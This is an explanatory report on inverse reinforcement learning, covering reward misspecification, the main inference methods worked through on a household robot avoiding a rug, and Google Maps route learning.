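# Learning reward functions from observed human behaviour: how robots use it and whether it should be encouraged

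## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward function that explains what someone does. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action based on how good it is for the person or robot. IRL is called inverse because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and the machine finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most of it. A robot that infers a reward function from watching people can use it to plan, even in places where it never saw anyone act. Engineers have used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter aerobatics and to predict which way taxi drivers will turn, and some researchers hope that machines will use it to learn human values.

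### The trouble with writing a reward by hand

Suppose a household robot has to push a box across a living room, and there is a rug in the way. Going straight across is quicker but dirties the rug. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), the robot crosses the rug because its designer rewarded it for pushing the box and left the effect on the rug out of its model. Judged by its reward, the robot has made no mistake. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) describes the same failure with a cleaning robot and a vase, and mentions the obvious fix of penalising the robot for knocking the vase over. That fix works if the designer thought of the vase, but a home holds many things that nobody thought of, and a reward for moving the box places no value on leaving them undamaged.

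Testing also tends to miss harms of this sort, because a robot that scratches the wall still delivers the box. According to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), side effects that don't interfere with the task are typically difficult to identify at design time.

Besides remembering to include the rug in the reward, the designer must decide how many seconds of delay a clean rug is worth. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) gives the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway, which might earn +1 whenever it brings its speed closer to that of the traffic it is joining and −1 whenever the difference grows. This reward ignores how much room to leave, so the designer goes back and tunes it. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers corresponded with people who had published on self-driving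 cars. The sample was small, but the teams behind all eight publications for which they obtained an account of the reward design had adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Work on reward design continues, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites several attempts to use language models in it.

The reward in chess is easy to specify. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, examples they borrow from Christiano and colleagues, have no such scoring rule. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle. Most people can ride one but would struggle to answer.

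### The inverse problem

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot, the box and the rug are in the living room. An action is something the robot can do next, such as pushing forward or turning left. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state; a push may work nine times in ten and slip the tenth. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. The reward function $r$ scores each state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now.

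A policy $\pi$ is the robot's strategy, a rule for which action to take in each state, possibly with probabilities. Its value from a starting state $s$ is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes $r$ and looks for the $\pi$ with the highest value. In IRL, as Arora and Doshi define it, the learner has an MDP with no reward in it, plus a record of what someone did, and must find the $r$ that best explains the record. Usually it does not search among all conceivable rewards. It assumes that $r$ is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as the distance to a pedestrian or whether the box is on the rug:

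$$r(s,a)=w_1\phi_1(s,a)+w_2\phi_2(s,a)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

The weights $w$ are then what the robot has to learn.

As an invented example, suppose the direct route takes four steps, two of them on the rug, and the route around the rug takes six. Each step carries a penalty of 1, each step on the rug carries a further penalty of $c$, and there is no discounting. Crossing the rug then has a total penalty of $4+2c$ and going around has a total of 6, so if a person reliably goes around, and she is choosing the route with the lower penalty, her $c$ must be above 1. A robot that watches her can learn this without anyone programming it in. If someone then moves the sofa and the route around grows to twelve steps, the robot can recalculate, but it can't tell which route to take. It should cross if $c$ is below 4 and go around if $c$ is above 4, and the person's earlier detours are consistent with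 both.

The example also depends on a feature for rugs, which somebody had to give the robot. Without it, the detour would look like a slightly inefficient walk and the robot would learn nothing about rugs. Some methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network, but the robot's description of the room must still include the rug. IRL on its own therefore saves the designer from setting the weights, but someone still has to work out what might matter.

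### Copying, rating and inferring

A robot can learn from people without inferring any reward. In behavioural cloning, the programmer records the actions a person takes in different states and fits a policy that copies them. Researchers in 2002 used roughly this method to teach basic soccer skills to AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The method is convenient because it doesn't assume that the demonstrator acted well or had any particular goal. The drawback is that the robot learns the action without the reason for it, which matters when the surroundings change. If the demonstrator turned left at a doorway to avoid a rug, the robot keeps turning left after the rug is removed.

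IRL infers a reward from the observed behaviour, and that reward can then be used to learn a policy. In the helicopter work, engineers recorded an expert operator, inferred how the operator traded off 24 features, and used the resulting reward to train the helicopter in advanced manoeuvres through reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi credit this work with bringing IRL much of its early attention. Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they hold that a reward carries over to new conditions better than a policy does, because even a small change in the environment can make a policy useless while the operator's goal stays the same.

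Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also learns a reward, but it uses people's judgements of the machine's behaviour, whereas IRL uses observations of people's own behaviour. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained a simulated robot to do backflips by repeatedly asking a person which of two samples of the robot's behaviour was better. The person could make these comparisons without being able to do a backflip.

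### What the robot watches, and what it learns about

Robots can get data on human behaviour in several ways, some more informative than others. For the freeway case, Arora and Doshi suggest passive observation, using existing recordings of ordinary drivers on entry ramps who weren't trying to teach anyone. Rawat and Rust describe work for Google Maps in which Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Such data are plentiful and easy to collect, but they presumably include many people who were late or lost.

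In a deliberate demonstration, somebody performs the task for the learner's benefit. Demonstrations are scarcer than recordings of ordinary behaviour, but the demonstrator is trying to do the task well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) considers this setting and uses driving as an example. An expert can show how a driver trades off different goals, which is hard to write down.

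A correction comes after the robot has acted, as when its owner finds it on the rug, lifts it off and shows it the way round. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) formalised a similar situation as repeated inverse reinforcement learning. Their agent acts for one person in a sequence of tasks. Whenever it does worse than the person would have done, the person is surprised and provides a demonstration. The agent tries to keep the number of surprises down. Each correction is valuable because it addresses something the robot got wrong, but the robot has to make the mistake first.

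*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) extends inference to a less obvious kind of behaviour, writing a reward function. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a pot of gold and prefer dirt paths on the way. She never considers lava, and the robot drives into it. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants in surroundings without lava, and stay uncertain about anything she had no occasion to consider. A robot given a written reward would therefore still have to infer the intended one.

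Most of the working examples infer the reward for a particular task, such as flying a helicopter manoeuvre or merging. A robot could also learn a person's wider preferences, such as how she weighs a clean rug against a quick delivery, or tidiness against quiet. These are assumed to hold from one task to the next. Amin and colleagues, who consider one person and many tasks, fall somewhere between the two. Steinhardt and Evans, in a blog post on IRL, name Russell as the most notable proponent of using it to teach AI systems human values. Russell's example is a household robot that wouldn't cook the cat, even though nobody ever told it not to. Success at learning task rewards is weak evidence that IRL can learn these wider preferences, because twenty-four features may cover a helicopter manoeuvre, but nobody has a comparable list for everything that matters in a person's life.

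A robot does not have to adopt the reward it infers. Arora and Doshi distinguish learners that adopt an expert's preferences from learners that use them only to predict what somebody will do. A merging car, for example, may model the driver in the next lane to guess whether she will brake. Researchers have used IRL to anticipate pedestrians' movements and, in one project, to learn patrollers' preferences and route in order to get through the perimeter they were guarding.

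### Origins

Control engineers studied a version of this problem long before it had its present name. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) took a control law, a rule that turns measurements into control signals, and asked for all the performance indices under which it would be optimal. A performance index is the control engineer's counterpart of a reward, usually a loss to be minimised. Kalman gave a complete analysis for linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable, and it showed that some stable control laws are not optimal for any loss of this kind.

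A year later, in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a contractor report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) asked by what criterion a human operator might be performing optimally. Their data were inconclusive, and some existing mathematical models of operators did not fit the theory. They also warned that a free enough choice of loss can make even an unstable system "optimal". On the forward problem, they wrote that engineers found optimal performance very hard to define and fell back on a "cut-and-try" procedure, changing the index until they got a result they judged good. The designers of self-driving cars described much the same habit in 2021.

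Economists came to the problem separately. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. As Iskhakov describes the model in a teaching notebook, each bus comes in once a month, and Zurcher either gives it ordinary maintenance or replaces the engine. The state is the bus's mileage, and the unknowns are the costs that would make his choices sensible. Rust concluded that the data clearly rejected a model in which Zurcher considered only the current month ($\gamma = 0$) in favour of one in which he looked very far ahead ($\gamma = 0.9999$). Even with one man and two options, this conclusion was still open to dispute decades later. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, points out that the test's p-value was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and he found two types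 of error when he recoded the model and reprocessed the raw data.

Economists wanted such models to predict behaviour under conditions that had never held. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has varied it little. Past purchases alone are a poor basis for forecasting the effects of a large tax cut, but a model of what car buyers want can at least produce a forecast. Rawat and Rust see the same divide in machine learning between IRL, which infers preferences, and cloning, which summarises behaviour.

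Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, asked machine learning researchers how to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment, including its body. He meant the question to cover animals as well as people. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, presented three algorithms, one of them for the realistic case in which the learner has only a limited set of observations. They also pointed out that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal, a difficulty the field still faces.

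### The positions in dispute

Roboticists who favour IRL hold that robots do better with inferred rewards than with hand-written ones or copied actions. Some safety researchers add that a robot has a reason to let people correct it if it learns its goal from them and allows that it may have the goal wrong. Some critics reply that behaviour does not determine what people want, however much of it the robot sees. Others worry that a robot will serve people badly if it mistakes their slips and bad planning for preferences. Still others think that what people choose is the wrong standard for what a robot should do, even if the robot reads their choices perfectly. Another objection is that whoever can infer what people want can use that knowledge to steer them. Some researchers would have robots help people without inferring what they want, for instance by keeping people's options open.

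## How a robot turns observations into a reward and a plan

Take the room with the rug again, this time with a person who is less consistent. Path A takes 4 steps and crosses the rug, and path B takes 6 and avoids it. A single weight $w$ now covers the whole crossing (earlier, each step on the rug had its own penalty), so the reward for a path is

$$R=-\text{steps}-w\times\text{rug crossings}$$

Path A is then worth $-4-w$ and path B is worth $-6$, so B is better by $w-2$. The robot watches the person make ten trips, eight by B and two by A. It already knows the layout of the room and which features to count, but not $w$.

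If she had taken B all ten times, the robot could conclude little more than that $w$ is probably above 2. The two crossings are a nuisance for the oldest IRL methods, but later methods need them to estimate $w$.

### Winning by a margin

A robot can't identify a person's reward just by looking for one under which her behaviour is at least as good as anything else she could have done. A reward of zero for everything meets that condition, because then no behaviour is better than any other. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell addressed this in 2000 by requiring the observed behaviour to beat every alternative by a margin. The maximum-margin method picks the reward that makes this margin widest.

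Path B's reward exceeds path A's by $w-2$, so if the person always took B, the method would raise $w$ to the limit the programmer had set. The robot would learn to avoid the rug, but the size of $w$ would depend on that limit rather than on the strength of her preference.

The method does worse when she takes the detour on eight trips in ten. Her average trip has 5.6 steps and 0.2 crossings, so its average reward is $-5.6-0.2w$. This is $0.8(w-2)$ more than she would get by always taking A, and $0.2(w-2)$ less than by always taking B. Always taking B would therefore earn more if $w$ is above 2, and always taking A would earn more if $w$ is below 2. The best the method can do is $w=2$, where her behaviour and both alternatives earn the same reward. The robot would conclude that she has no preference between the paths, even though she avoided the rug eight times in ten.

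Ziebart and colleagues made this complaint more generally in 2010. They argued that a margin method treats the demonstration as clearly better than the alternatives, even though real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the features always leave out something the person cared about.

Maximum margin planning (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) deals with part of the problem. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes. First, the person's behaviour must earn more reward than any alternative, by a margin that grows with the difference between them. Second, it may fall short of that margin, but with a penalty. Suppose the required margin in the rug example equals the share of trips on which the two behaviours differ, which is 0.8 for always taking A and 0.2 for always taking B. If the penalty is high enough, $w$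 is 2.6. The robot now at least infers that she would rather avoid the rug. But the value 2.6 depends on how the programmer chose to measure difference, and the ten trips don't determine which measure is right.

### Matching the person's totals

Abbeel and Ng, in their 2004 work on apprenticeship learning, gave up on finding the true weights. Their method works with feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature that a policy collects:

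$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $w$ is the vector of weights and $\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's feature totals. A robot whose totals equal the person's therefore achieves the same value as she does, whatever her weights are, so it doesn't need to know them. If $w$ has length at most 1 and the two sets of totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, the two values differ by at most $\epsilon$.

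In the algorithm Gammelli and colleagues describe, the robot keeps a growing list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the person's behaviour outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin, works out the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the margin falls to $\epsilon$ or below.

Suppose the robot in the rug room starts with A on its list, and $w$ can be at most 5. The weight that puts the person furthest ahead of A is 5, and the best path at $w=5$ is B, so B joins the list. In the second round, no weight puts her ahead of both paths, so the margin is zero and the algorithm stops. In the textbook's version, the robot then adopts the policy on its list with totals closest to hers. Here that means taking B every time, which gives 6 steps and no crossings, compared with her 5.6 steps and 0.2 crossings.

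The weight in the final round is $w=2$, which gives the same uninformative tie as before. Rawat and Rust note that matching the totals is enough for imitation but does not identify the weights. The guarantee covers only the room in which the robot compared its totals with the person's. If somebody rearranges the furniture and the detour becomes longer, the robot has no totals of hers to match, so it needs the weight.

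### A probability for every choice

Later methods build the occasional bad choice into the decision model, the assumed link between what a person wants and what she does. Most of them assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often but not always:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward a person can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly she favours better actions. She chooses at random when $\beta=0$ and almost always takes the best action when $\beta$ is large. Rawat and Rust use $\beta$ for the discount factor, which is $\gamma$ here, and express the noise through a scale $\sigma$, which corresponds to $1/\beta$ in this report's notation.

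Each trip past the rug involves a single choice, so $Q^*$ for a path is just the reward of that path. With $\beta=1$,

$$P(B)=\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-4-w}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-2)}}$$

The odds of B over A are therefore $e^{w-2}$. The person chose B with odds of 0.8 to 0.2, so

$$w-2=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.39,\qquad w\approx 3.39$$

Under this model, she minds crossing the rug about as much as taking 3.4 extra steps. The estimate depends on her two crossings, because if she had never crossed, the best-fitting $w$ would be infinite. It also depends on setting $\beta$ to 1, which the ten trips cannot confirm.

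### Bayesian IRL

A single best-fitting number hides how little ten trips can establish. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, instead keeps a probability for every candidate reward. The robot starts with a prior $p(r)$, its beliefs before seeing anything, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices $\mathcal{D}$ under each reward:

$$p(r\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\;p(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}P(a\mid s,r)$$

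It then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the robot considers only three values of $w$ and starts by giving each a probability of one third.

| $w$ | Chance of B on one trip | Probability of the ten trips | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.00000003 | about 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00098 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.0051 | 0.84 |

The robot has almost ruled out the possibility that she doesn't care about the rug. By its estimate, $w = 4$ is about five times as likely as $w = 2$, and the average value of $w$ is 3.68.

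*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for learning the whole distribution over rewards: several rewards may explain the same behaviour equally well even with endless data, and real data are limited. A robot that has an estimate of its uncertainty can plan for the average case or guard against bad ones, for example by maximising its average return over the worst tenth of the possibilities. In the paper's simulated grids, this caution lowered the method's average return considerably and barely improved the worst cases.

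The obstacle to Bayesian IRL is computation. To score one candidate reward the robot needs $Q^*$, and to get $Q^*$ it has to solve the whole planning problem for that reward. Ramachandran and Amir's procedure does this many times over. Bajgar and colleagues run the calculation in the other direction. They keep a distribution over the values $Q^*$, from which the reward follows by subtraction:

$$r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

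The reward for a step is its total value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Using a neural network to represent the distribution let the researchers train on the raw pixels of two Atari games, which they describe as a first for Bayesian IRL.

Bayesian IRL also helps explain the margin methods. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin algorithm picks the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards close to zero almost everywhere, so an engineer who uses it is making an assumption about what people want, perhaps without noticing.

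### Maximum-entropy IRL

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues reached almost the same formula by starting from feature matching instead. Many behaviours can match the person's totals, and they had the robot assume the most random one, because anything less random would assume more than the data require. They measured randomness by entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a path.

With only two paths, an average of 0.2 crossings is enough to fix the probabilities at 0.8 for the detour and 0.2 for the path across the rug. If we add a path C that passes the rug on its other side and also takes 6 steps, the person's totals are the same however her detours are divided between B and C. Maximum entropy divides them evenly, giving each path a probability of 0.4.

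When the outcomes of actions are certain, the distribution with the highest entropy has the form

$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{\exp\big(w\cdot f(\tau)\big)}{Z(w)}$$

where $f(\tau)$ is the list of feature totals along the path and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerators over all paths. This is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1$, except that it covers whole paths instead of single steps.

To find $w$, the robot looks for the weights that make the observed paths most probable. The logarithm of a path's probability is $w\cdot f(\tau)-\log Z(w)$, and the derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is the average of the feature totals under the model. Averaged over the observed paths, the gradient is therefore

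$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\mu_{\mathcal{D}}}_{\text{observed}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[f(\tau)\big]}_{\text{expected}}$$

The robot raises the weight on a feature when the person's behaviour contains more of it than the model predicts, and lowers the weight when it contains less. Rug crossings enter the reward with a minus sign, so the robot raises $w$ when the model predicts too many of them. At $w=0$ the model predicts 0.88 crossings per trip and the person makes 0.2, which gives a gradient of 0.68. At $w=2$ the gradient is 0.3. At $w=3.39$ the model predicts 0.2 crossings and the gradient is zero. At $w=4$ the gradient is slightly negative, so the robot lowers $w$.

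In a real house the robot can't list every path, so it works through the states instead. A backward pass computes how good each state is:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

A forward pass then calculates how often a person following the resulting policy would visit each state, which gives the expected totals. The robot adjusts the weights by a small multiple of the gradient and repeats the process. Every round requires a model of what each action leads to and, in the classic version, a complete list of states. These requirements limited the method to small problems.

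Path C also shows how maximum-entropy IRL differs from Bayesian IRL. At $w=2$ all three paths are worth $-6$, and maximum-entropy IRL gives each a probability of one third. Ramachandran and Amir's version of Bayesian IRL models each choice separately. If the person first decides whether to cross or go around and then picks a side, crossing gets a probability of one half and B and C get a quarter each, although all three are equally good. Rawat and Rust call this label bias. It also affects what the robot infers. With path C in the room, eight detours in ten imply $w\approx 2.69$ under maximum entropy, because two of the three routes avoid the rug and chance therefore explains more of the detours. The choice-by-choice model still gives 3.39. If a detour took three extra steps, a robot using the maximum-entropy model would cross the rug, while one using the choice-by-choice model would go around.

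Ziebart and colleagues revised their 2008 method in 2010. The original version's entropy covers all the randomness in a path, including chance events the person doesn't control. When outcomes are uncertain, this biases the model towards taking risks, because it treats good luck as something a person can choose. The revised version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the person's choices.

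Rawat and Rust point out that this version is nearly identical to the economists' model of choice over time, the kind Rust fitted to the bus engines. The two fields interpret the noise differently. Economists assume the person takes the best path every time, given something the observer can't see. Perhaps she was carrying hot soup on the two trips across the rug. Bayesian IRL treats those two trips as mistakes, and the ten observed trips are consistent with both interpretations.

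### Methods for larger problems

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel published in 2016, applied the maximum-entropy gradient to robots with continuous movements. As Rawat and Rust describe it, a neural network replaces the weighted sum of hand-picked features, and the robot estimates the expected totals from sample trips instead of computing them over all states. The samples come from a partly trained policy, so the robot must reweight them. If the policy takes A on half its trips while the current reward implies A on a fifth of them, each sample of A counts as 0.4 of a trip and each sample of B as 1.6. The robot also improves its policy for only a few iterations before updating the reward again, which avoids most of the planning.

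Adversarial methods train a network, called the discriminator, to distinguish the person's behaviour from the robot's, instead of comparing totals. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the robot learns to make its behaviour hard for the discriminator to distinguish from the person's. If the robot begins by always taking A, the best possible discriminator gives a trip along A a probability of $0.2/(0.2+1)\approx 0.17$ of being the person's, and a trip along B a probability of 1, so the robot shifts towards B. Once the robot takes B eight times in ten, as the person does, the best possible discriminator gives a probability of one half for either path, and training ends.

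This method needs only samples of behaviour, not a model of the room. But by the end of training both paths have the same score, so the robot can't use the scores to work out how to treat rugs in another room. Scores from earlier in training don't help either, because they depend on how the training environment works.

Adversarial IRL, the work of Fu, Luo and Levine in 2018, gets a reusable reward out of the contest by fixing the form of the discriminator:

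$$D=\frac{\exp f}{\exp f+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

If $D$ is one half everywhere, then $\exp f$ must equal the robot's own choice probability $\pi$. If we treat each path past the rug as one action and leave out $h$, the difference in $f$ between B and A is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, which again gives $w\approx 3.39$. In a longer task, $h$ accounts for the advantage of being in a good position in this particular environment, and the robot keeps only $g$ as its reward. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ and $h$ separate properly if the outcome of every action is certain and the true reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust consider these conditions rare in economic applications, and without them the separation is only approximate.

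This adversarial training tends to be unstable, because the reward and the policy keep changing in response to each other. Non-adversarial methods make one small improvement to the policy, take one gradient step on the reward, and repeat. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shows that several of these methods, which look quite different, all maximise the likelihood of the expert's behaviour. The gradient is again observed minus expected behaviour. Some of these methods learn only the values $Q$ and derive the reward from them afterwards. This takes less computation, but the derived reward depends partly on how the training environment works and transfers less well to other environments than a reward learned directly.

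A step that is too large can make the fit worse. In the rug example, the gradient at $w=0$ is 0.68. A step of 20 times the gradient would take $w$ to 13.6, where a crossing is so improbable that the reward fits the ten trips worse than it did at the start. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the robot maximise a stand-in for the likelihood, which equals the true likelihood at the current reward and never exceeds it elsewhere. Any change from the current reward that raises the stand-in therefore raises the likelihood at least as much. Their proof assumes that the robot computes the best policy exactly at each step, but their practical algorithm only approximates this, with adaptive step sizes. The guarantee also covers only how well the reward fits the trips, and a reward that fits them perfectly can still be wrong.

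The calculations so far assume that one person made all ten trips. The trips could equally have come from a household in which one person always goes around the rug and another always walks across it, in which case $w=3.39$ describes neither person. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a simulated grid of grass, rock and water. Ten paths from a walker who liked grass were mixed, without labels, with ten from a walker who liked rock. The algorithm alternates between estimating which walker made each path and refitting each walker's weights with the maximum-entropy gradient.

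It also marks a square as off limits to everyone if no observed path entered it and prohibiting it would make those paths more probable. It found the water this way, but it also marked some dry squares that neither walker had any reason to visit. A household robot using the same method might infer that the corner behind the sofa is forbidden because no one goes there.

### Planning in a new room

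With $w\approx 3.39$, the robot can act in rooms where it has never seen anyone walk. Suppose the direct route through a new room crosses one rug and the way around takes three extra steps. The extra steps reduce the reward by 3 and crossing the rug reduces it by 3.39, so the robot goes around. If the detour takes four extra steps, the robot crosses the rug.

A robot that copies the behaviour from the ten trips learns to go around eight times in ten when the detour takes two extra steps, but it has no basis for deciding what to do when the detour takes three or four.

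The robot's body may also differ from the person's. Suppose the robot turns in a wide arc and needs 9 steps for a detour that she makes in 6. Its five extra steps outweigh the 3.39-step penalty for crossing the rug, so it should cross where she would go around. This assumes that she would mind the robot crossing the rug as much as she minds crossing it herself, which is doubtful if she walks in socks and the robot has just come in from the garden.

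The cut-off between three steps and four is also not very reliable. If she had crossed on three trips instead of two, the estimate would have been 2.85 and the robot would have rejected the three-step detour as well. The Bayesian robot with three candidate values happens to reach the same cut-off as the simple estimate, because its average of 3.68 also lies between 3 and 4. If it planned for the worst tenth of cases, it would set the penalty for a crossing at 4 and rate the four-step detour and the crossing equally.

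### Two uses for the same reward

In the new room the robot took the person's reward as its own objective. It could instead keep a different objective and use her reward only to predict where she will go. Suppose it is carrying a tray and has to stay out of her way. In the room with the three-step detour, the Boltzmann formula gives her a 60 per cent chance of going around and a 40 per cent chance of crossing. With the four-step detour, the chance that she crosses rises to 65 per cent. The robot can use these probabilities to plan its own route, even if its own objective ignores the rug. Ziebart and colleagues used their 2008 method in this way to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

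When a robot uses the learned reward to predict what a person will do, it has to account for her lapses, because it could collide with her even if she crosses the rug by mistake. When the robot instead adopts the reward as its own objective, it should leave the lapses out, since copying her choice probabilities would make it cross the rug on two trips in ten for no reason.

Forecasting with a learned reward and pursuing it as the robot's own goal also fail in different ways. A forecast only needs the reward to reproduce what people do, whether or not they truly want it, while a robot that pursues the reward needs it to be right about what they want. But a forecast also depends on what the person believes. If somebody has moved the sofa and she hasn't noticed, she will set off on a detour that is longer than she thinks, and a robot that predicts her path from her reward and the true layout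 will get it wrong. Rawat and Rust describe work in cognitive science by Baker and colleagues that allows for this by modelling people as planners who may act on false beliefs.

A household robot would probably need to use her reward in both ways at once, to decide how to treat the rug and to predict when she will be in the way.

### Choosing what to watch

So far the robot has learned from whatever trips the person happened to make, but it could learn faster by choosing the situations in which it watches her. Bajgar and colleagues let their algorithm pick the starting point of the next demonstration. One version picks the starting point expected to give the most information about the reward. Another aims to reduce the risk that the robot's policy falls far short of the best one. In a simulated moon-landing game, both versions learned faster than an algorithm that picked starting points at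 random.

In the rug example, how much the robot learns depends on which choice it watches her make. The robot holds a probability of 0.84 that $w$ is 4 and 0.16 that it is 2. If the detour takes ten extra steps, she will almost certainly cross the rug under either value, and the robot learns almost nothing. It learns more from a detour of three extra steps, because she would go around 73 per cent of the time if $w$ is 4 and 27 per cent of the time if $w$ is 2. If she goes around, the probability that $w$ is 4 rises to 0.93. If she crosses, it falls to 0.66.

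A robot that shares the room could set up such a test itself, for example by parking its box where the way around the rug takes three extra steps instead of two. This can make the person walk further, so the robot should do it only if the result could change what it does. If the robot will only ever meet one-step detours, it doesn't need the test, since it should go around whether $w$ is 2 or 4. The result matters if the robot faces a three-step detour, but one trip isn't enough. Even if the person crosses the rug, the robot's average estimate of $w$ is still 3.3, so it still goes around. The estimate falls below 3 only after two crossings in a row, so the robot should either plan to watch several such trips or leave the box where it was.

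## The case that learned rewards make robots better

The robot in the rug room could use its estimate of $w$ in rooms where it had never watched anyone walk. Roboticists who favour IRL claim the same advantage for real robots. A reward is also a compact description of what someone wants. Arora and Doshi add that if a new environment contains new states, engineers may only have to extend the reward to cover them.

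Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that learns how to drive across a city by studying an expert's routes. With IRL, the robot could learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and then look for such roads even at junctions the expert never reached.

The engineers' other argument is that people make trade-offs they can't write down. According to *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), finding a reward that captures what motivates real drivers is slow and tedious, but demonstrations are easy to get from recordings of traffic. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, applies the same argument to choosing a route. A good route balances arrival time against tolls, directness and road surface, and the right balance depends on the vehicle and the place. The routes people take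 are often Google's best evidence of that balance.

### Routes for Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues tested these claims in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023, final version 2024), which they believe was the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. They treated the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn onto the next one. Every step has a reward of zero or less until the driver reaches the destination, so the best route is the one with the smallest total penalty. The features include predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type.

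The demonstrations were de-identified trips by people using the app's navigation. The researchers removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million from other dates. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and covered about 100 road segments.

Most IRL methods need repeated planning, which takes a lot of computation on a graph of this size. The researchers divided the world into regions, trained a separate reward for each, and merged segments that offered only one way to go. Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, also combines two planners. The faster one finds the single best path to the destination with an ordinary graph search. The slower one gives some probability to every path, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The method first uses the faster planner to value each segment at the reward of the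 best path from it, then runs $H$ rounds of the backward pass from maximum-entropy IRL, starting from those values.

The resulting model describes a driver who considers every path for the next $H$ turns and assumes the single best path after that. Suppose a turn leads to two equally good routes, each worth $-6$. The faster planner counts only the best route, so it values the position after the turn at $-6$. The slower planner counts both routes, so it values the position at $\log(2e^{-6})\approx-5.31$.

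Three methods from the previous section are special cases. Setting $H=0$ gives maximum margin planning, $H=1$ gives Bayesian IRL, and an unlimited $H$ gives maximum-entropy IRL. Setting $H=10$ gave the best results and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan similarly, comparing routes in detail for the next stretch and approximating the rest.

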